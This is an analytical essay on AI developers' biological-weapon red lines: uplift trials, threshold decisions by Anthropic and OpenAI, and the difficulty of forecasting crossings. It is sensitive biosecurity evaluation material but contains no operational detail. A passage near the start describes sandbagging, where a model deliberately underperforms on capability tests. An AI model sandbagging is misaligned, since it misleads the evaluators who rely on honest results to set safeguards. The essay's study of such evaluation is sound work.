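
### Ruling a red line out

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. These tests measure abilities a model would need to help a novice, so a model that lacks those abilities hasn't crossed the line. A model that has them may still be of little use to a novice.

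Suppose that 20 of 100 models have crossed a red line, and that 19 of those 20 score high on a test, but so do 40 of the other 80. Only one of the 41 models that score low has crossed the line, so a low score is good evidence that a model has not. Of the 59 that score high, 19 have crossed it, so a high score raises the chance from 20% to 32%. That is a reason to investigate further but far from proof.

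The test becomes useless as models improve. If 76 of the 80 models below the line also score high, a model has a 20% chance of having crossed the line, whatever its score.

OpenAI aims for evaluations with high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of models over the line that a test catches, and precision is the share of high scorers that are over the line. In the first version of the example, recall is 95% but precision is only 32%. A developer needs high recall to rule out that a model has crossed the line, and can usually get it by setting a low pass mark. Confirming that a model has crossed requires high precision, which probably takes evidence about people.

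A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the evaluators failed to elicit its best performance. OpenAI watches for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If it found sandbagging, it would either look for a testing method that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### Anthropic's trial of weapons planning

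Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is the best documented because the company published both a human trial and the levels it used to interpret the result. The red line was CBRN-3, the predecessor of CB-1.

In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a line. Most of its evaluations were rule-out, because rule-in evaluations are much harder to run and typically involve human uplift trials.

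For the trial, Anthropic hired participants through two outside companies and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. These ratios compare average scores, not success rates, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors than the internet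 group.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the line.

The upper level is hard to make sense of. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If 100% was the top score, no model could have reached that level. Anthropic also gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either.

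The lower level, 2.8, is more useful, but the trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below it. Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining the ranges. If they are standard deviations among about nine people per group, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from less than 2 to more than 3.5. Other likely meanings would make it wider. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 as safely below 2.8, though Anthropic didn't give it as its reason.

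It is also unclear what a 2.8-fold improvement on a written plan would mean for real attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. It chose a level similar to the one from its threat analysis to be conservative.

### Why a result below the limit led to stronger safeguards

Under the policy in force, the version of October 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each red line. It had to identify the likely routes to harm, show that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that realistic attackers couldn't get useful results from it, and forecast informally how far scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the line. In a footnote, the company anticipated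 a period, possibly a long one, when it could neither show that models were close to a line nor rule out the risk.

The planning trial was one of several tests of Opus 4, and their results pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | In the acceptable range |
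| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | Above the upper mark |
| Long virology task 2 | As above | 72% | In between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above 22.1% | Reached, but an earlier model had also reached it |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Not reached |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Not reached |

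One could cite the first virology task as evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the line, and the knowledge questions as evidence that it had not. Deloitte's red-teamers likewise noted substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people.

Anthropic put most weight on the trend across models. In its report on the new safeguards, the company explained that Opus 4 had done clearly better on key evaluations than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it could not rule out the need for the stronger standard, ASL-3. It had begun preparing ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 would need it. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had still not determined whether the model required the protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the line. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers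 Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the first real test of the company's policy.

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the lower standard, ASL-2, because it judged from all the evidence that the model was below the line. Sonnet 4's scores of 55% and 64% on the virology tasks were also too high to rule out a crossing under Anthropic's own thresholds. On the planning trial, Anthropic accepted a result of 1.70 times as safe but not one of 2.53 times, so in practice it was stricter than its published threshold of 2.8 times.

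### OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks online. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in the biological and chemical category although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

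The automated tests showed no clear jump. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models tested at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but the median expert did better. On questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

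SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.

These tests came closest to measuring uplift in a survey of seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse. They thought the model could significantly help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. These users are more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's red line. The experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced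 person by months. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

OpenAI based its decision largely on how small improvements add up. Its previous models were already very close to the High threshold, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI believed that recent improvements, even if each looked minor, could together bring a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI decided that this model had crossed the threshold, rather than the one before or after.

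Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". This argument is about the consequences of being wrong. If the safeguards are affordable and the possible harm is enormous, a fairly small chance that the model has crossed the line is enough to justify them.

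### A loss of confidence, not a measured crossing

Anthropic and OpenAI each acted because they no longer trusted their case that their model was below the line. Neither reported an uplift above a stated size. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times, which was below its own limit, and OpenAI cited no uplift figure in explaining its decision. OpenAI now says it has acted this way "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that a model has reached a threshold.

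Few developers could cite an uplift figure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. The count evidently leaves out some older work, such as OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

Developers tend to give later models the same classification. OpenAI used almost the same words when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Once a developer has treated a model as having crossed a red line, it has little reason to find out whether the model really did, because it expects the next one to be more capable.

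The timing of such a decision depends on what the model can do, which tests the developer ran, how much doubt the developer will accept, and probably whether the safeguards are ready. Ho and Berg regard OpenAI's o4-mini as roughly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies knows how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. OpenAI released o4-mini before ChatGPT agent and did not treat it as High, so two models of similar ability were on different sides of two similarly worded lines.

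### Why Anthropic changed its policy in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance and its board approved. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each red line. It said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might flag a model well before it reached the level that mattered. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one beforehand was impractical.

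The same revision also dropped the 2023 policy's sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the point at which tests gave a warning and the red line. Anthropic kept a buffer as an aspiration but concluded that the science wasn't mature enough to set its size. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A fourfold increase in effective computing power would still prompt a new round sooner.

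Anthropic didn't stop setting marks for individual tests, as the Opus 4 results show. But a score no longer decided anything by itself.

By February 2026 Anthropic had also found its red lines hard to apply, writing that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high, either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

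Anthropic had looked for better evidence. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures in a real laboratory. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic then supported a much larger laboratory trial, presumably the one by Hong and colleagues. It found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

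Anthropic had hoped that red lines would create agreement, because it could use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade other developers and governments to act. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a line, it added its own safeguards, but it conceded that this uncertainty made a weak case to anyone else.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because of ambiguity, but it also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the requirements for more capable models without help from other companies and governments. It could have made those requirements loose enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The current policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

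### Too much discretion, or tests that are too weak?

Holistic judgement may be biased because the company making it wants to release the model. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a line, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI notes that crossing a line could lead to costly requirements or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed. The 2026 version reduces that incentive by making the consequences milder. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which GovAI describes as "grading its own homework", and independent review of its Risk Reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

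The decisions of 2025 don't fit the simplest version of this worry, since both companies chose the more restrictive classification when they could have defended the other. But both could accept the consequences, and Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave at a line like OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a halt. Anthropic faced a harder test when it judged whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2. It decided that the model had not, and gave doubt less weight than it had in 2025.

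Other critics are more concerned with the evidence. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders knew so little about most of the remaining tests that they had to take the results on trust. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed rubric for planning an attack could help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg still thought the company was largely justified in strengthening the safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, even though they didn't provide strong evidence of it.

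Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers were reassured too easily and for too long. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology procedure, and they conclude that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. One of the three was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under its lower standard. If they are right, Anthropic was wrong to conclude that the model had not crossed the red line. However, their evidence is the quality of the models' answers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with newer models did not clearly outperform novices without them.

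Fixed tests with automatic consequences would limit developers' discretion, but the results from 2025 support Anthropic's reply that such tests become outdated. Two rules that would have been easy to check would have led to different outcomes. A rule based on beating the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test would have required the stronger safeguards for Sonnet 3.7, before Opus 4 existed. Opus 4 wouldn't have needed them under a rule that used the 33 knowledge questions. It answered 17 better than the experts, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

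That is a good reason to let developers replace tests and weigh them against each other, but a weaker reason not to state in advance which tests count most and what combination of scores would change the decision. Anthropic could have published a new plan for each model without being bound by an old one. Even the imperfect marks it set for Opus 4 were useful, because readers could see that the company had departed from them and ask why.

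## What exactly would a forecaster have to predict?

Suppose that in January 2025 two people bet on whether an AI model would cross the red line for helping novices make known biological weapons by the end of the year. The one who bet yes could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both applied the safeguards meant for such models. The other could reply that, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with that summer's models did no better than novices without them. Both would have their facts right, but they couldn't settle the bet because they hadn't agreed on what they were predicting.

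The question "when will the line be crossed?" can refer to three different events:

- The true effect: access to the model would raise the success rate of the people named in the red line, compared with the named baseline, by at least the required amount.
- A trial result: a particular experiment, with its own participants, tasks and pass marks, shows an effect of that size.
- A declaration: the developer announces that a model has crossed the line, or decides to treat it as if it had.

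### How each can happen without the others

A model can have a real effect that no trial shows, because nobody runs a trial or the trial is too small. The laboratory trial, for example, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial can also show a large effect that the people in the red line would not get, if its participants or tasks differ from those the red line describes. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices were more than three times as accurate with models as without. A forecast that "a trial of 2025's models will find at least a doubling" would have been right about this trial and wrong about the laboratory one.

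Developers can treat a model as having crossed a red line before they know whether it has. Participants in the laboratory trial had Claude Opus 4 from their first session in June 2025, about a month after Anthropic released it under the stronger ASL-3 standard. In August they also got GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treated as High capability. Both developers were already acting as if these models had crossed the line, yet the trial found no significant gain for the novices using them. The developers had acted because they were unsure whether the models had crossed the line, and the trial was too imprecise to settle the question.

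The reverse is possible too. A developer with no safety framework would declare nothing, however much its model helped people.

### What a forecast needs besides benchmark trends

A forecaster predicting the true effect has to know which people the red line refers to and how good they will be at using models by the date in question. In the laboratory trial, some participants with access to models exchanged almost no text with them, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). Students who have used chatbots for years might benefit more from the same model.

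Unless the developer has fixed the baseline at a past year, the forecaster also has to predict how much search engines and other tools will improve, because those improvements reduce the measured uplift.

There will be a trial result only if somebody pays for a trial and starts it early enough. Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the laboratory trial and the publication of its results. A similar trial would have to start by about April 2027 to publish results by December 2027, and it would not cover any model released that autumn.

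The rules can also change. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level because of constraints in the experiment. They did this after the laboratory trial ended but before they knew which samples came from which arm. Their reason was legitimate, but such a correction can determine whether a forecast comes true even if AI's capabilities stay the same.

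A declaration depends on how cautious the developer is and how hard it tests the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined an automated test that Anthropic used for its red line on novel weapons, and estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, a larger budget might have raised the model's score and made it harder to rule out that the model had crossed the line.

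Declarations can also come suddenly. In a 2026 announcement about cyberattacks, OpenAI said it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks some model is 90% likely to reach a certain benchmark level within two years. If one does, somebody is 50% likely to run a trial of it and report the results before the two years are up. If that happens, the trial is 40% likely to show that the model doubles novices' success rate. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%.

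| Outcome by the date | Probability |
|---|---|
| No model reaches the benchmark level | 10% |
| A model reaches it, but nobody completes a trial | 45% |
| A trial takes place and does not show a doubling | 27% |
| A trial takes place and shows a doubling | 18% |

The most likely outcome is that a model reaches the level and nobody finds out how much it helps novices. In more than half of the cases where no trial showed a doubling, the reason would be that no trial had taken place, so the lack of such a result would not show that the model was safe.

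The forecaster might also think the developer is 70% likely to have made a precautionary declaration by the same date. This can be much higher than 18% because a developer with enough doubt can make a declaration without a trial. The two probabilities can't be added together, since a developer would probably also make a declaration if a trial showed a doubling.

Scaling trends, the fairly regular improvements in AI as developers use more computing power and better methods, mostly inform the 90%. A forecaster who was certain that a model would reach the benchmark level would raise the 18% only to 20%. Certainty that somebody would run the trial would raise it to 36%, but whether the trial happens depends on funding, staff and willing participants. Trends could inform the 40% only if earlier trials had shown how uplift changes with benchmark scores. They partly inform the 70%, because developers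 use benchmarks when deciding what they can rule out, but that decision also depends on how cautious the developer is.

Predicting the true effect requires another probability. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a model at the benchmark level is 60% likely to really double novices' success rate. The trial has a 65% chance of showing a doubling if the effect is real and a 2.5% chance if it isn't. The trial's overall chance of showing a doubling is then 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.40, which is the 40% in the example. The chance that a model reaches the level and has the true effect is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

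The same forecaster can therefore give 54%, 18% or 70% as the chance that "the line will be crossed". A trial that failed to show a doubling would lower the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the effect is real from 60% to 35%, which wouldn't settle the question.

### What experts expected from a benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the largest published attempt to connect benchmarks with biological risk. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about what AI models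 could do.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team. Most forecasts were off by more than five years on a question that concerned only a benchmark score and involved no novices.

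The risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% in April 2025, when o3 met the forecast's condition. People making a conditional forecast picture the circumstances in which they expect the condition to be met, but it can be met in other circumstances. Experts who imagined a model that could match top virologists may also have imagined other abilities they expected to arrive by then, including the ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work. o3 may not have had those abilities.

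The generalists seem to have put less weight on the benchmark. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forum post that draws on the study, gives their median forecast as 0.38% without the condition and 0.7% with it. Their median less than doubled, while the experts' median rose fivefold.

Even a perfect forecast of uplift would leave much of the risk undetermined, because the experts' estimates also depended on what developers and governments would do. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With strong protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

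### Predictions of the laboratory trial

The best test of whether people can predict uplift is a survey taken before the laboratory results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each arm would complete the three core tasks. The table shows the median predictions and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

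| | Internet arm | Model arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Almost every forecaster expected too many successes. The predictions for the model arm were clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. The median forecast of 12% for the internet arm was more reasonable, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

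The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the success rates, and those of the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues warn that these comparisons are noisy. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

The groups rank differently when their forecasts are judged by the size of the effect. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3. Hong and colleagues later combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may have been about right on how much the models would help. However, dividing one group median by another only roughly indicates what individuals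 believed, and the interval is wide enough to include the superforecasters' ratio too.

Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects. Lowering predictions of uplift somewhat would be an easy correction, but forecasters have often made the opposite mistake about benchmarks. In an earlier tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave chances of only 7% to 20% to the scores that models went on to achieve on three benchmarks. Experts gave somewhat higher chances but still underestimated progress. Because people have underestimated how fast scores would rise and overestimated how much the resulting models would help novices in a laboratory, applying the same correction to all AI forecasts would make one of these errors worse.

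Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. The median forecaster expected 7% of the model arm to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If the internet arm stayed at 6.6%, the 2030 rate would be about 1.7 times as high, still short of a doubling five years after developers began treating models as having crossed the line.

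These forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held novices back. The forecasters also agreed more closely than the evidence seems to justify. Half of the predictions for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, but one extra success in an arm of 77 people changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

The survey also shows that forecasters connected a trial result only loosely with harm. Before they knew the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Experts in the institute's earlier study had also estimated 0.3%, but associated a 1.5% risk with models meeting a virology condition. Models had met that condition by the time of the later survey. The definitions and the people differed slightly, but the later panel evidently did not treat the benchmark result as a fivefold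 increase in risk.

After learning the trial's result, 26 forecasters lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. For a hypothetical 2026 trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the expected risk. This seems reasonable, since many other things would have to happen before an outbreak, but no trial has tested these judgements.

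### Predicting what a developer will announce

Forecasters have also tried to predict declarations, and the wording of the question matters a great deal. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their answers with what had happened by the end of 2025.

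The respondents predicted most benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research. Their largest miss was on cybersecurity competition tasks, where they predicted 62% and the best model scored 82%.

The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI concluded that they had underestimated uplift, meaning how much models could help non-experts. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI first applied the High safeguards while saying that it lacked definitive evidence of uplift. The respondents could have been right about uplift and wrong about how cautious OpenAI would be. Epoch AI also cited the Forecasting Research Institute's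 study as a similar underestimate of uplift, but participants in that study underestimated a benchmark score. When forecasters predicted uplift itself, for the laboratory trial, they overestimated it.

OpenAI also changed its definitions while the forecasts were open. Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In April 2025 OpenAI moved that ability up to Critical. It also removed persuasion from the framework, so nobody could score the respondents' 40% forecast for that category.

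On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* could settle as yes only if Anthropic asserted "without hedging" that a model was ASL-3. After Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the market's creator planned to settle it as yes. The creator decided to wait after another trader objected that Anthropic had said it had not determined whether the model needed those safeguards.

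An undated copy of the market shows a probability of 89%, while *AI and Biological Risk*, written after the safeguards were in place, quotes 37%. The post also quotes 65% for a question on whether OpenAI would report a High system by the end of 2025, although OpenAI had already treated two systems as High. By then traders were probably disagreeing about what a sentence meant, so better information about the models would not have helped them.

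The companies' own statements gave forecasters good reason to expect a declaration soon, even without knowing how large the uplift was. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that models in the near future might need stronger protections, and it applied them at its next launch. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it declared High in July.

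FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, a forecast from November 2026, relies heavily on this kind of evidence. It gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed one of its next red lines, or activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. The main reasons are that Anthropic has already determined that it, as a company, met its threshold for AI research, though it named no particular model, that it has planned new safeguards for January, and that it is due to publish another Risk Report around February. The main doubts are that a newly public company may word its announcements cautiously, delay the report or rename its thresholds. This evidence helps predict whether Anthropic will make a declaration, but it reveals very little about how much a model would help anyone make a weapon.

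### An attempt to put dates on the thresholds

*AI and Biological Risk* tried to forecast the underlying abilities. It divides help into "basic support", which needs no advanced research, and "advanced support", which does, and gives a median date for each kind of user:

| Ability | Median date |
|---|---|
| Basic support for experts | Already reached |
| Basic support for novices | Late 2025 |
| Advanced support for experts | Late 2026 |
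| Advanced support for novices | Early 2028 |

The post equates basic support for novices with OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-3, and advanced support for experts with OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-4. It bases its date for the novice threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, and the companies' statements that they were close to the threshold or could not rule out having crossed it.

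Whether the forecast of late 2025 was right depends on what counts as the event. If precautionary declarations count, it was several months late, because those came in May and July 2025. If the developer has to judge that its model has the capability, the forecast was nearly a year early. In June 2026 Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but in September it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have them. If the forecast was about the true effect, nobody can say whether it was right, because the laboratory trial ended a few months before the forecast date without a clear answer.

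Few biological tests were available for judging advanced support for experts, so the post used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every four months. Two doublings would take it past eight hours by April 2026. Models reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a quarter as long, so reliable eight-hour work would take another two doublings, until December 2026. The post assumes that a model with this ability could also help experts develop novel biological weapons.

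The software part of the forecast was fairly accurate, and may even have underestimated the pace of progress. By June 2026 METR could no longer find an upper limit to Mythos 5's ability on its hardest software tasks. The biological assumption was less accurate, at least for predicting when a developer would declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, and judged the same of Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It cited weaknesses in scientific judgement and invention, which a test of long software tasks with clear answers may not detect.

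On another reading, the forecast was right and slightly late. Anthropic also thought in June that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors. That is close to what the post meant by advanced support for experts, and it might have met Anthropic's earlier wording of the line. The post leaves open whether "significant" help means doubling the speed of development, halving the budget or something else. Until that is settled, a forecaster can correctly predict what models will be able to do and still be wrong about whether a developer will say they have crossed the line.

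### Can benchmark trends still give early warning?

Supporters of benchmark forecasts can reply that a forecast can serve as a warning without measuring uplift precisely. A developer needs time to build safeguards, and would accept starting a year too early to avoid starting a month too late. In 2025, o3 matched top virologists in April, the first declarations followed in May and July, and the laboratory trial that summer still found no clear benefit to novices. If this order is typical, benchmarks give developers warning before novices can benefit much. Anthropic used its early start to test and refine its protections before it knew whether they were necessary.

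Some evidence also links higher test scores to more help. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, summarises a virology uplift trial that Anthropic ran with the model. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, generally matching or slightly beating earlier models. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only two models and doesn't involve hands-on laboratory work.

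Researchers could get more convincing evidence by repeating one laboratory trial with several generations of models, keeping the tasks, the baseline and the kind of participants the same. With four models, if scores and uplift were unrelated, the uplift results would fall in the same order as the scores only one time in 24. Each trial would need to be larger than the one in 2025, because chance could easily put four imprecise results in the wrong order even if uplift did rise with scores.

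Researchers could also test the warning directly. Before each new trial, they could show the models' benchmark scores to some forecasters but not others, then ask both groups to predict the result. If the forecasters who saw the scores were consistently more accurate, the scores would be useful, even though they are indirect. Parry and colleagues have already recorded forecasts for a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial, which would be a starting point.

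A forecaster would also have to predict how long substantial uplift would take to appear after models reached some score. A developer could plan around a gap that was usually six to 18 months, but the score would be of little use for deciding when to act if the gap ranged from zero to ten years. Nobody has measured this gap even once, because no laboratory trial has shown a clear effect on novices. Developers would also need a harder test than the current virology benchmark, which can't give the same warning again.

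## Can red lines be reworded so that they can be measured and forecast?

Removing the comparison from these red lines would be the simplest way to fix much of the trouble with them, but a model could then cross a line without helping people do more than they already could with a library. For example, a developer could set the line at 10% of novices finishing a task with the model's help. If 10% of novices can already finish the task with textbooks, 10% will also finish it with textbooks and a useless model, and restricting the model would protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards a comparative baseline as necessary for measuring marginal risk.

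Most proposals for better lines therefore still rely on the comparison at some point. They include standardising the trials that measure uplift, using cheaper tests of the model to decide when a trial is needed, adding warning levels below the line, and requiring developers to argue that the risk is acceptable.

### A standard trial

Anthropic's results show why a standard would help. Vaccaro and colleagues list two of its trials in which people used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The uplift ratios were 2.1 and 1.5. Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 on the same kind of plan and 1.8 on a different biological planning task. If the red line were an uplift ratio of 2, each model would have one result above it and one below.

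The most detailed protocol so far is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Amazon and weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights. It divides the question of uplift into three parts: who takes part, which weapons and stages of an attack the study covers, and how much better the plans must be. Amazon's red line refers to anyone who is not a subject-matter expert, which the framework replaces with a minimum and maximum level of expertise for each kind of weapon. For biology, participants must have completed at least one relevant college-level course, such as microbiology, but not a degree in biology or a related field.

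An engineer who has never taken such a course fits Anthropic's description of a novice but falls below this floor. Gupta and colleagues exclude such people because they probably couldn't act on a model's advice. They also exclude people above the ceiling, who could already plan an attack, because including them would inflate the measured effect. The second reason is weak, since a comparison with a control group already subtracts what people can do without the model. The ceiling also excludes the people SecureBio expects to be the first offenders, who were almost capable without a model.

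One of the study's three groups spent six hours writing plans without the model, then returned on a second day to revise them with it for four hours. Another group wrote plans without the model and did not return, and the third wrote plans with the model from the start. People without the model could use the internet through a traditional search engine. Gupta and colleagues call the model's help in writing a new plan "generative" uplift and its help in improving an existing plan "revisionist" uplift.

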